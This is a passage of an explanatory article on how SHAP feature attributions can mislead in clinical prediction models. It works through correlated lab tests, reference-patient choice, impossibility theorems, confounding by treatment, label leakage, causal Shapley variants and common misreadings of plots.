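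Adding creatinine, again as a perfect copy of urea, gives three features and six possible orders. Urine output comes first in two of them and adds 4 points. In the other four it comes after urea, creatinine or both, and adds 12. Its score is ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 12 = +9.3. Urea adds 8 points in the two orders where it comes first, 16 in the one where it comes directly after urine output, and nothing in the three where it comes after creatinine. Its score is ⅓ × 8 + ⅙ × 16 = +5.3, and creatinine's is the same.

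| Feature | Without creatinine | With creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Urea | +12 | +5.3 |
| Creatinine | not included | +5.3 |
| Urine output | +8 | +9.3 |

Urine output has replaced urea as the top feature, even though the prediction has not changed and the new test added no information. The SHAP values of the two blood tests sum to 10.7, so adding them together doesn't restore the earlier value of 12.

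One solution is to treat urea and creatinine as a single feature, "kidney blood tests", which the software reveals all at once. This restores the original +12 and +8. It also removes the conflict in the first example, where interventional and conditional SHAP both give the pair +20. However, the explanation no longer separates the two tests, though a doctor would often read them together anyway.

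*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. Its method is a type of neural network that learns the groups during training, but for a clinical model, a doctor could choose most of the groups by hand.

### Which patients to compare with

The choice of reference patients also changes the scores, even when the features are independent. Suppose an additive model raises the log-odds of death by 0.04 for each year of age and by 0.08 for each mmol/L of urea. For an 80-year-old patient with a urea of 20 mmol/L, each interventional score is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the reference patients' mean.

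| Reference patients | Mean age | Mean urea | Score for age | Score for urea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inpatients | 70 | 10 | +0.40 | +0.80 |
| Healthy adults | 45 | 5 | +1.40 | +1.20 |
| Patients of similar age with kidney failure | 80 | 22 | 0 | −0.16 |

When the patient is compared with all inpatients, urea is the main reason for the high predicted risk. When the comparison is with healthy adults, the main reason is age. When it is with similar patients, urea slightly lowers the predicted risk. The prediction is the same in every row, and all three explanations are correct because each explains the gap between this patient's predicted risk and that of a different group.

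A doctor on a kidney ward probably has the last comparison in mind, while the software may be using the first. Kumar and colleagues point out that the average prediction may not match anything a user would consider normal. If most patients have a predicted risk of 2% and a few have 60%, the average could be 10% even though no patient's predicted risk is close to that.

Sundararajan and Najmi see the choice of reference case as an advantage if the analyst makes it deliberately. For a person whose loan application was rejected, they suggest a reference case with the same unchangeable features, such as age, so that the whole score is attributed to features the person could change. The medical equivalent would be a reference patient of the same age and sex. The plot would then show only what distinguishes this patient from others of that age and sex, but a doctor would have to know that a zero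 for age does not mean age is harmless.

A single fixed reference is the quickest option to compute, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that there is rarely a neutral one for tabular data. An all-zero reference makes little sense in medicine because no living patient has a blood pressure or potassium of zero. Average values can also describe an unrealistic patient, because the average of a yes-or-no feature such as "on a ventilator" is a fraction.

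Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared the variants on five datasets, including one of clinical measurements from pregnancies. Choosing reference cases by their predicted risk concentrated the scores on the fewest features, which makes a plot shorter. But those scores were also the most sensitive to small changes in the inputs.

### Small samples and noise

Even after analysts agree on a version and a reference population, their scores can differ because they usually use only a sample of that population. In the model above, suppose the ages of inpatients have a standard deviation of 15 years. The mean age of 100 randomly chosen inpatients will typically be off by about 1.5 years, which shifts the score for age by 0.06. With only 10 inpatients, it will typically be off by 4.7 years, which shifts the score by 0.19. The correct score is +0.40, so 95% of samples of 100 would give a score between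 about 0.28 and 0.52, and 95% of samples of 10 between about 0.03 and 0.77.

Rerunning the explanation with the same reference patients will not reveal this error, because every run uses the same wrong mean. KernelSHAP's other source of error, sampling only some groups of features, does make the results differ between runs. An analyst can check for both by repeating the calculation with a new set of reference patients.

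Conditional SHAP needs far more data because it can use only patients who match. If one in ten reference patients matches on each of three independent features, only about one in 1,000 matches on all three. With continuous measurements such as laboratory values, exact matches may not exist.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no one else in the data shares any of the patient's exact values, every feature gets the same score, including those the model ignores. As soon as the software reveals one feature, the patient is the only match left, so the average output over matching patients jumps to the final prediction. The first feature revealed is credited with the whole difference, and averaging over all orders gives each feature an equal share.

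In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements makes every value unique, and all ten features then get identical scores. The usual fix is to accept near matches instead of exact ones. But Sundararajan and Najmi got different scores with a matching threshold of 0.1 standard deviations than with 0.2, and there was no obvious way to choose between the thresholds.

Analysts can avoid matching by assuming a statistical distribution for the features, as Chen and colleagues did. In their simulations, stronger correlations made the sampled conditional scores converge more slowly. This is a problem for hospital data, where measurements are usually correlated.

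Scores can also vary sharply from patient to patient without any sampling error, because the model is irregular. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues examined the scores for age in a model of heart disease for one patient and the 50 most similar people in the data. Some of those neighbours had positive scores and others had negative ones, even when they were almost the same age. A doctor who saw only one patient's plot could not tell that the scores of similar patients differed in this way.

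### What a theorem about SHAP can rule out

Several researchers have proved that SHAP scores can be useless or misleading. The proofs are sound, but each applies only to a particular question and class of models.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether SHAP scores can show how a model would respond to a small change in one feature. A model that uses only potassium, which is dangerous when too low or too high, might predict a 20% risk for both a patient with a potassium of 2.8 mmol/L and another with 6.2. If its average prediction is 10%, potassium gets a score of +10 percentage points for both patients, but raising potassium would lower the first patient's predicted risk and increase the second's.

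The theorem is about what someone can learn from the scores alone, though a doctor could sort out this case using medical knowledge. With one feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the model's average prediction. The model can therefore behave in any way near the patient's value, rising or falling, and still produce any score, because adjusting its outputs far from that value changes the average. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this result to many features and to every method that meets two conditions: its scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline, and in a model without interactions it scores each feature as if it were the only one. SHAP meets both conditions.

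Suppose a reader uses a feature's SHAP score as a test of whether the model's output rises or falls with that feature. In the worst case, the test's sensitivity and specificity add up to no more than 1, which is what a coin toss achieves.

The result applies only to model classes flexible enough to contain such counterexamples. These include ordinary neural networks but not linear models. Because a worst case is weak evidence of how a typical model behaves, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a simple family of curves with one feature, they proved that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time.

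They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether such a change would affect it at all. On the simpler tabular data, LIME and methods based on the model's slope could do better. On images, no method did much better than chance.

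Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with the changed value. A hospital with access to the model can do this, so their theorem matters less there. It does count against anyone who infers the effect of the change from a published plot. They cite a clinical-trials study whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival result, although values near zero do not show this.

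*Sum-of-Parts* calls the theorem unsurprising because nobody should expect a simple sum to capture a highly non-linear model. That is mathematically fair, but many people read a positive score as "more of this raises the risk", and the experiments suggest that this reading is often wrong for real networks.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a stricter definition of relevance. They count a feature as relevant only if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are. They prove that irrelevant features can get non-zero scores, that relevant ones can get zero, and that both can happen in the same explanation.

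In the shipwreck example in SHAP's documentation, the model predicts that all children survive. A boy's age therefore guarantees his prediction and his sex is irrelevant, but SHAP still gives his sex a score of −0.145.

A feature that matters can have a SHAP value of zero if its effects cancel. Suppose a model's average output is 10%. It is 16% if only a patient's norepinephrine treatment is known, 30% if only the septic shock is known, and 24% if both are known. Knowing only about the drug raises the output by 6 percentage points because the drug is a sign of severe illness. If the shock is already known, adding the drug lowers the output by 6 points because it then shows that the patient is being treated. The drug's SHAP value is ½ × 6 + ½ × (−6) = 0, even though the output would be 30% instead of 24% if the drug were unknown.

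One defence of SHAP is that logical relevance and average contribution are different quantities. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that a score of zero for a feature of "paramount importance" will mislead people whatever its official meaning. Both points have some merit. The zero for norepinephrine is the correct average, but a doctor who took it to mean that the model ignored the drug would be wrong.

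*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist by constructing functions with yes-or-no inputs and giving equal weight to every combination of inputs. It does not show that they are common in models trained on patient data. The strict definition of relevance also fits a yes-or-no decision better than a percentage risk, which almost any feature can shift a little.

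Günther and colleagues (2025) ask whether a reader learns anything from the scores beyond the prediction itself. Suppose a doctor knows only that the model is a decision tree and that it predicts 30% for this patient. Many different trees would give that prediction, and the SHAP scores rule some of them out. Günther and colleagues call the scores informative if this narrows down what the model could predict for some sample of other patients.

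If a tree model can have unlimited depth, the SHAP scores for an 80-year-old can't be used to infer anything about its prediction for someone a week older. The scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for records that share at least one value with the patient being explained. A deep enough tree can place every other patient in a tiny region that contains no such record, and predict anything there without changing the scores. The same holds for additive models whose terms can change arbitrarily sharply.

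The scores do become informative if the tree's depth is limited, but the theorem covers only a single tree. Although boosted trees in medicine are usually shallow, adding up many of them can amount to one very deep tree. The mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues had 6,765 trees with a depth of up to four, so a single equivalent tree could need a depth of as much as 27,060. With a limit that high, the theorem may guarantee little in practice.

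The negative result assumes continuous features, so that two patients almost never share a value. Hospital data contain many yes-or-no features and rounded measurements, so patients often share values. For example, about half of all patients are the same sex as this one. The theorem does not directly cover such data.

How much a reader can learn from SHAP scores depends on what else they know about the model. In a later paper, Günther and colleagues prove that the scores become informative if they come with a guarantee that they stay nearly the same over a stated range of similar patients. A developer with access to the model can check this, but a doctor who sees only a single waterfall plot cannot.

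### When explanation methods disagree

Analysts who run SHAP alongside another method often get conflicting answers. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022), 84% of the data scientists said they had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. That figure doesn't measure how often explanations conflict.

Some conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. If a model adds 0.04 to the log-odds for each year of age, and the reference patients have a mean age of 70, a 60-year-old gets a SHAP score of −0.4 for age. A method that reports the model's slope gives +0.04. Both results are right. The SHAP score is negative because this patient is younger than the reference average, and the slope is positive because getting older would raise the predicted risk. Counting this as a disagreement would overstate the problem,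 and averaging the two results would give a meaningless number.

Changing the model can alter an explanation as much as changing the method. In *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four types of model on data from 1,500 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. The models had similar accuracy, and SHAP ranked the same three features at the top for all of them, but the order of the other seven varied widely. For example, body mass index ranked last in both logistic regression and a single decision tree but much higher in the boosted trees.

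Correlation probably explains part of this. Body mass index overlaps with other features, such as waist-to-hip ratio and high cholesterol, so a model that already uses those may gain little from adding it. Salih and colleagues warn that a feature can get a low score for this reason even when it is strongly associated with the disease.

They also ran LIME on all four models for the same person. Alcohol consumption counted towards a prediction of heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. Because the models were so similar in accuracy, a hospital choosing among them would have had little reason to prefer one explanation of alcohol's role over another.

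## What medical knowledge does a SHAP explanation leave out?

The waterfall plot for the patient with high urea and low urine output gives those findings scores of +12 and +8 percentage points. It doesn't show whether the urea level is slightly raised or dangerous, which disease accounts for both findings, why a doctor ordered the tests, or what to do next.

The right treatment can depend on which disease caused the abnormal results. Dehydration raises urea and reduces urine output, and doctors treat it by giving fluid. A failing heart can produce the same two results because the kidneys get too little blood, but doctors often treat it by removing fluid. If the model's inputs are the same for both patients, their SHAP scores will also be the same.

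Critics say SHAP explanations lack clinical grounding, meaning they aren't linked to medical knowledge such as normal ranges, disease mechanisms or guidelines. Some of these gaps are in the plot, which could show more information. Others are faults in the model, and SHAP can help expose them.

### Average is not the same as normal

SHAP explains a prediction relative to the average of the reference patients, who may all be very ill, so that average can be far from a healthy value. Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied a heart failure cohort and collected danger thresholds for their model's features from the medical literature. Two of the cohort averages listed below are past the threshold.

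| Lowest value in the first 24 hours | Cohort average | Danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen saturation | 90.1% | 91% or below |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 44.7 mmHg | below 50–55 mmHg |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 36.5 mg/dL | 43 mg/dL or above |

Suppose an additive model raises the predicted risk as diastolic pressure falls. A patient with a pressure of 48 would get a risk-lowering score because 48 is above the average of 44.7, even though the table counts it as critically low. A blood urea nitrogen of 30 would also get a risk-lowering score, although healthy adults are usually below about 20. The cohort's models are more complex, so individual scores could differ, but they are also relative to other intensive care patients.

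The thresholds are also imperfect. The oxygen threshold comes from an early-warning score for single readings, and the lowest value in a whole day will cross it more easily than a single reading would. Still, software could print a normal range beside each value, as laboratory reports do, without changing SHAP.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of a medically absurd pattern in a risk model comes from a 2015 pneumonia study by Rich Caruana and others. As Padmanabhan and colleagues recount, a model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had received more aggressive care, which the model did not account for.

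Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients with pneumonia have asthma. All 100 go to intensive care and 5% of them die, although 20% would have died on an ordinary ward. Of the other 900, 10% die. A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma predicts a 5% risk of death for those who do and 10% for the rest. The baseline is therefore 9.5%, and asthma gets a SHAP value of −4.5 percentage points for patients who have it.

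That score correctly describes the model, and the model's predictions are correct for past patients, given the treatment they received. But when a hospital uses those predictions to decide who needs intensive care, a patient with asthma looks safe enough for the ward, where the risk is 20%.

On the plot, the bar for asthma looks just like the bar for being young. SHAP doesn't compare scores with medical knowledge, so it can't mark either one as suspicious. A developer who sees asthma on the risk-lowering side of a beeswarm plot may well investigate, so SHAP can help expose the fault, but only if the developer knows that asthma should raise the risk. With an obscure laboratory test, few people would notice that the sign was wrong.

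The missing information is the treatment that patients with asthma received. Deleting asthma from the model would not repair it, because the predicted risk for these patients would rise only to 9.5%, less than half their risk on the ward.

### Norepinephrine as a sign of severe illness

Doctors give norepinephrine to raise blood pressure in patients with shock, so the people who receive it are usually very ill. In the heart failure cohort, 40.9% of the patients who died had received it, against 19.5% of those who survived. Of the 2,725 patients who received the drug, 718 (26%) died, compared with 15% of the whole cohort. The other three drugs in the model, dobutamine, dopamine and phenylephrine, were also more common among those who died.

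These figures can't show whether norepinephrine helps or harms. A drug that saves lives can produce the same pattern, as in this invented group of 1,000 patients:

| | Given norepinephrine | Not given it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe shock | 160 patients, 40% died | 40 patients, 50% died |
| Mild or no shock | 80 patients, 8% died | 720 patients, 10% died |
| Everyone | 240 patients, 29% died | 760 patients, 12% died |

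If the treated and untreated patients in each row are otherwise alike, the drug reduces deaths by a fifth in both rows. Yet the overall death rate is more than twice as high among treated patients as among untreated patients, because most treated patients had severe shock.

A model whose inputs include norepinephrine but not shock predicts a 29% risk for a treated patient. The baseline is 16%, so the drug's SHAP value is +13 percentage points. A doctor who read that as a reason to stop the drug would raise the risk of a patient with severe shock from 40% to 50%.

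A model that also has shock as an input predicts 40% for that patient. Interventional SHAP, which fills in unknown values from random reference patients, now gives norepinephrine −4.7. The score has changed sign because the model has one more input, although the drug's effect on patients is the same. Conditional SHAP, which uses only reference patients who match the known values, gives norepinephrine +5.5 even in this better model, because being on the drug suggests that a patient is in shock.

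Real models fall somewhere between these two. The heart failure model includes blood pressure, which partly measures shock, but norepinephrine raises blood pressure. A patient on a high dose can have a nearly normal reading while still in severe shock, so the yes-or-no input for the drug may be the model's best indicator of shock. The list of thresholds doesn't help, because it gives only "use vs no use" for all four drugs.

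### Ordered tests and hindsight

Hospital data also reflect what staff were worried about. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) studied 297,861 people, of whom 33,088 went on to lose physical function. Albumin, a blood protein, was missing for 32.1% of those who declined and 51.4% of those who did not, because doctors test sicker people more often.

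From these figures, about 15% of people with an albumin result later declined, against 7% of people without one. Having been tested is therefore associated with about twice the risk, even before the result is considered. If a model can tell measured values from missing ones, its SHAP value for albumin may partly reflect the doctor's decision to order the test. That signal would disappear if a hospital began testing everyone, and users could not tell this from the SHAP plot.

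A more serious problem is that a model may learn from information that would not be available when it makes a prediction. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three types of model to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, using 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records. The models appeared to perform very well, ranking a patient who died above one who survived about 97% of the time.

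Hospitals finalize a stay's diagnosis codes only after discharge. Cardiac arrest, brain death and "encounter for palliative care" were among the codes that most raised the odds of death, but none would be available in time for a useful prediction. Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 well-cited models trained on MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from that stay.

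Ramadan and colleagues ranked the codes with odds ratios and the models' built-in importance measures instead of SHAP, but SHAP would very likely have ranked many of the same codes highly. A reader might find a SHAP plot of them reassuring, because palliative care and cardiac arrest are sensible reasons to expect a death. The problem here is timing rather than medical knowledge, and a SHAP plot doesn't show when each value was entered.

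The heart failure system may have the same problem. It adds features based on each admission's codes in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and its sample explanation mentions acute respiratory failure, which was also among the strongest predictors in Ramadan and colleagues' study. If those codes come from the final diagnoses, this model also uses some information that wouldn't be available when the prediction is made. The effect on accuracy can't be large, since the same ranking measure rose only from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77 when Chandrasekaran and colleagues added the features.

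SHAP has helped researchers catch such problems. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on notes from 1,956 spine operations to predict which patients would go home the next day. Although they had excluded notes by date, SHAP scores for individual words showed that the model relied on terms such as "discharge" and "dc", which often meant that a doctor had already planned the patient's release.

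Cho and colleagues masked those words in the training notes and retrained the model. Its predicted probabilities became more realistic, but it did not consistently get better at telling the two groups apart, and it found fewer of the patients who went home. The method also needed knowledge from outside SHAP, because the researchers masked a high-scoring word only if it was on their own list of discharge terms. Even then, they could not fully separate leaked decisions from legitimate signs of recovery.

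*Can Physician Expertise Improve Machine Learning Identification of Delirium?* (2026) reports that a feature derived from delirium diagnosis codes was among the strongest in the SHAP results. The researchers concluded that their model was better at helping staff detect delirium than at warning of it early. Learning this from the SHAP plot was useful, but it depended on someone recognizing the code.

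### Is it enough to explain the model?

SHAP's defenders reply that it is meant to explain the model, not the disease. Padmanabhan and colleagues say such explanations describe associations the model has learned, and a feature may score high because it stands in for something nobody measured. On this view, a score of −4.5 for asthma is a success because it shows what the model does.

The defence is right about what the scores mean. It also holds fairly well for normal ranges and disease mechanisms, because doctors already know these. A specialist doesn't need a plot to know why kidney failure raises urea, and could spot the asthma problem at once if the bar were large enough to notice.

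Doctors are much less able to fill in missing facts about the data. A doctor at the bedside cannot tell that past patients with asthma went straight to intensive care, or that a code entered the record after discharge. Only the developers can find this out, and they need to do so before anyone uses the model. Ramadan and colleagues recommend that every paper state where each type of variable comes from and when it becomes available. A hospital could ask for the same statement before buying a model.

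We can separate the model's faults from the explanation's by asking which ones a better model would fix. Much of the trouble in the cases above comes from the model, and recording the treatment, measuring the shock properly and removing the late codes would fix it. But even a better model would not add a normal range to the plot, name a syndrome or suggest a treatment, so those omissions are faults of the explanation.

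Some misleading signs would also remain. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, diabetes and carbohydrates both raise blood glucose, and breakfast has no effect on who has diabetes. By the paper's formula, a patient with a glucose of 130 mg/dL has an 87% chance of diabetes after eating 40 g of carbohydrate, but only a 1% chance after 80 g, because the bigger breakfast accounts for the high reading.

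For the patient who ate 80 g, a perfect model predicts a 1% probability of diabetes, and conditional SHAP attributes −8.3 percentage points to carbohydrates and −5.6 to glucose. The carbohydrate score is consistent with good diagnostic reasoning, since a doctor would also discount a glucose reading taken after a large breakfast. It is misleading only if read causally, which would lead to the absurd conclusion that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

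Martin and Haufe give a similar example with body mass index (BMI), where the mistake is easier to make. In their simulated data, a high BMI causes diabetes, yet it gets negative scores when the model also uses the patient's blood sugar as an input. Few doctors would believe that breakfast prevents diabetes, but they could easily mistake a negative score on an unfamiliar protein or drug for a discovery.

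### Better features and groups

The simplest way to add medical knowledge is to give the model features that doctors already use. The heart failure model uses total urine output over the first day, in millilitres. The threshold in the literature is less than 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour, for at least six hours. A total of 1,200 mL averages 0.83 mL/kg per hour for a 60 kg patient and 0.42 for a 120 kg patient. Only the second is below the threshold, but the model can't distinguish these patients because weight is not among its 18 clinical features.

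A feature for urine output per kilogram per hour would solve this, because its SHAP value would refer to a quantity with a known danger level. Adding it requires a recorded weight, hourly measurements and a retrained model. Familiar features make a plot easier to check, but they don't guarantee a good model. The delirium model included variables that its developers had constructed in this way, and several contributed to its predictions, but it still missed many cases.

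Developers can also score related features together. The most basic case is a clinical variable that software has split into several columns, such as one for each possible answer. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) therefore reports SHAP importance for each original variable instead of each column.

Larger groups of features could follow the way doctors think. The sample explanation from the heart failure system links high urea to cardiorenal syndrome, in which heart and kidney failure make each other worse, and low urine output to poor blood flow through the kidneys. A SHAP calculation could treat those two kidney findings as one group, which would score +20 for the patient at the start of this section. But someone has to choose the groups, and a feature such as blood pressure belongs to several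 syndromes. The +20 would also not be a diagnosis, because dehydration would give the group the same score. A total near zero could hide one alarming value and one reassuring value that cancel out.

### Putting causes into the scores

Other researchers change the calculation itself. In *Causal Shapley Values*, the value of a group $S$ of known features is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

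Here $f$ is the model, $X$ is the full set of features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The term $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the features in $S$ to the patient's values by intervention, so that only what they cause changes with them. If shock leads doctors to give norepinephrine, setting "severe shock" makes the drug more likely, but setting "norepinephrine" doesn't change the shock.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional averages but allows only feature orders in which a cause comes before its effects. The method therefore lacks the symmetry property of ordinary SHAP.

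For the patient with severe shock who is on norepinephrine, the four methods divide the same 24-point rise as follows:

| Method | Severe shock | Norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +28.5 | −4.7 |
| Conditional | +18.2 | +5.5 |
| Causal | +25.7 | −1.9 |
| Asymmetric, shock first | +25.8 | −2.0 |

The causal version can also split a score into direct and indirect effects. Shock has a direct effect of +28.5 on the prediction and an indirect effect of −2.8, because shock prompts a treatment that lowers the predicted risk. A doctor would recognize this relationship, which none of the other rows shows.

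The method requires a full or partial causal order for the features, and a judgement about whether features without an order influence each other or share a hidden cause. In *shapr* (2025), a software package for both methods, the user supplies this information. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal assumptions would cancel the benefit. Asymmetric values can also change sharply when someone declares an order between two features that have no effect on each other. In one example in *Causal Shapley Values*, two equal scores of ¼ become 0 and ½. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) reports further counterintuitive results and shows that the method behaves better with generalized additive models.

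Neither method would fix the pneumonia model. If asthma is the only relevant input, its score is −4.5 under all four, because the calculation can only divide credit among the features the model has. Adding intensive care as a feature might help. But if every patient with asthma received it, the data would contain no asthma patients treated on the ward, and a model could not learn their risk there.

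There are few tests on clinical data. In one, Frye and colleagues used one-second brain recordings from an epileptic seizure dataset, each divided into 178 steps. Ordinary SHAP spread the importance over the whole second, while the asymmetric version, which added the steps in time order, put most of it in the first 25. This means the later steps added little once the model had the earlier ones. Because each recording is an arbitrary slice of brain activity, the result doesn't show that seizures appear at the start of a recording.

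The most thorough test in medicine is in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), which studied relapse in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Its best model used the activity of 500 genes along with tumour stage, age, sex and tumour site. The model had a C-index of 0.754, meaning it correctly ranked about 75% of comparable pairs of patients by who would relapse first. Guessing would give 0.5.

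When they removed the genetic information, the C-index fell only to 0.731, which makes the genes look almost useless. But tumour stage partly reflects what the genes have done, so it can stand in for them. Van de Wiel and colleagues treated the genes as a group and divided the 0.254 above guessing among the features:

| | Drop when removed | Ordinary Shapley share | Asymmetric share, genes before stage |
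|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.023 | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | not reported | 0.091 | 0.062 |

van de Wiel and colleagues call the small drop misleading. That depends on the question. A biologist who wants to know how much of the predictable risk traces back to the genes has reason to prefer 0.173, if the assumed order is right. A hospital that already knows every patient's tumour stage and is deciding whether to pay for gene tests should look at 0.023. Van de Wiel and colleagues themselves warn against reading the shares as causal effects without further assumptions, and the model's predictions are the same whichever column one prefers.

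Martin and Haufe go further and calculate each feature's score while setting the other features by intervention. In the breakfast example, carbohydrates then score zero, which is correct if the question is what causes diabetes. Glucose still scores −5.6, so the scores no longer add up to the 14-point gap between the prediction and the baseline. The zero also hides that the model's use of the glucose reading depends on the breakfast.

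This version needs a complete causal diagram with no hidden common causes, which hospital data rarely allow. Martin and Haufe tested it on simulated data and on measurements of eight proteins whose causal relations were already known. *Causal Shapley Values* used bicycle rentals as its real-world example and called for studies of whether such explanations meet users' needs.

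## What do readers wrongly conclude from SHAP scores?

A doctor who knows that SHAP scores aren't evidence of cause and effect can still draw wrong conclusions from them about the model. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor using SHAP to check a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, age gets a score of −0.22. The doctor also has a dependence plot, a chart that plots each patient's SHAP score for age against their age. Most patients around 43 score between −0.3 and −0.1, while a 53-year-old scores zero.

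Three conclusions seem natural:

- Similar patients of a similar age have similar scores for age.
- This patient would have a higher predicted risk if they were older.
- The predicted risk rises with age.

Any of these conclusions may be true of a particular model, but the scores don't establish them. The first is safe to draw only if the model is stable, meaning its output changes little between similar patients. The other two are safe only if the model is additive.

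### Similar patients with different scores

The first conclusion is roughly right for most 43-year-olds in the model behind that plot, which had 100 boosted trees with a depth of three. It failed in a second model that Günther and colleagues trained on the same data, a random forest, which averages many separately grown trees. In that model, people of almost the same age had age scores with opposite signs.

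The trees in that forest had no depth limit, so the output can jump between two patients who barely differ. SHAP scores add up to the output minus the baseline, so some of them must jump too. If a model has ten features and its outputs for two patients differ by 2, at least one score must differ by 0.2 or more.

A stable model can still have unstable SHAP scores. One score can rise by 0.5 while another falls by 0.5, leaving the output unchanged.

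### Scores that rise while the risk falls

The second and third conclusions can be wrong even when the dependence plot looks orderly. In the boosted-tree model, Günther and colleagues found a patient whose 50 nearest neighbours had higher SHAP scores for age the older they were. But when the researchers changed only this patient's age, the prediction fell as age increased.

The plot shows only the score for age. If the model contains interactions, changing the age also changes the scores of other features. Günther and colleagues point to exercise-induced angina, chest pain brought on by exertion. Its score ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among the neighbours who had it, so something else, possibly age, was affecting the score.

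An invented model uses two features, age and angina, and angina raises its predicted risk more in younger patients. Half of the reference patients are 43 years old and half are 53, and a quarter of each group has angina. The baseline is 21.5%, and the SHAP scores are in percentage points.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Score for age | Score for angina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43, no angina | 10% | −5 | −6.5 |
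| 53, no angina | 22% | +5 | −4.5 |
| 43, angina | 40% | −1 | +19.5 |
| 53, angina | 36% | +1 | +13.5 |

On a dependence plot for age, both dots at 43 are below zero and both dots at 53 are above it. A reader would wrongly conclude that being older raises the predicted risk for everyone. For the 43-year-old with angina, being ten years older would lower the predicted risk from 40% to 36%. The age score would rise by 2 percentage points, but the angina score would fall by 6.

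The age score rises because half of it comes from the order in which SHAP reveals age first, when the model's output is still an average over patients with and without angina. Most of these patients don't have angina, and for them age does raise the risk.

In an additive model, each feature's score depends only on that feature's value, so changing the age changes only the age score, and the plot shows the whole change in the prediction. Günther and colleagues confirmed this with a model of 300 single-split trees.

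Few models that people explain with SHAP are additive, but a model may be nearly additive among similar patients. Suppose that, for each of the $d$ features, patients in some region who share the feature's value also have nearly the same score for it, with an average variance of at most $\varepsilon$. Günther and colleagues prove that an additive model can then reproduce the predictions in that region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$.

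The guarantee is loose. With ten features and scores that vary by a standard deviation of 0.05, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0025 and the bound is 0.25, which allows a typical error of 0.5. In log-odds, that is the difference between a 40% and a 52% risk. The actual error is often smaller, because the bound covers the worst case, in which all ten scores deviate in the same direction.

### The same score at different risks

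A simpler mistake is to read the −0.22 for age as 22 percentage points. Günther and colleagues calculated their scores on the model's raw output, which for boosted trees is normally log-odds. On that scale, a score of −0.22 multiplies the odds by 0.80, which would lower a risk of 50% to 44.5% and a risk of 5% to about 4%.

A positive score works the same way. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 1.5, but the effect on the risk depends on where it starts:

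| Risk before | Risk after adding 0.4 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | +0.5 |
| 5% | 7.3% | +2.3 |
| 40% | 50% | +10 |
| 80% | 86% | +6 |

Converting each bar to percentage points doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the order of the bars. Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and two features each score +0.8 in log-odds. The first bar raises the risk from 10% to 19.8%, and the second raises it from 19.8% to 35.5%, so one feature seems to add 10 points and the other 16. Software can avoid this by calculating SHAP values directly for the percentages.

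### What readers get wrong in tests

Most people can read a SHAP plot well enough to find the longest bar and its direction. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues showed each of 438 people, most of them not experts in machine learning, one of six kinds of explanation for a series of loan decisions. The researchers asked them what the model had decided, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed towards yes or no. Those who saw SHAP's waterfall plot averaged 39.7 points, close to the best result, 41.2 for LIME.

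None of those questions tested the three conclusions above. One of the six displays, the ceteris-paribus profile, would have helped with the second, because it shows how the output changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. People who saw it averaged only 23.9 points, but the questions put them at a disadvantage because they had to work out each feature's importance from the shape of a curve.

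*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the third conclusion. In the study, 200 members of the British public saw explanations of a model that predicts the risk of chronic disease. One was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance to the model. Participants then judged statements such as "increasing one's BMI and Insulin would increase the predicted risk". The right answer was that they couldn't tell from the chart, because it didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk.

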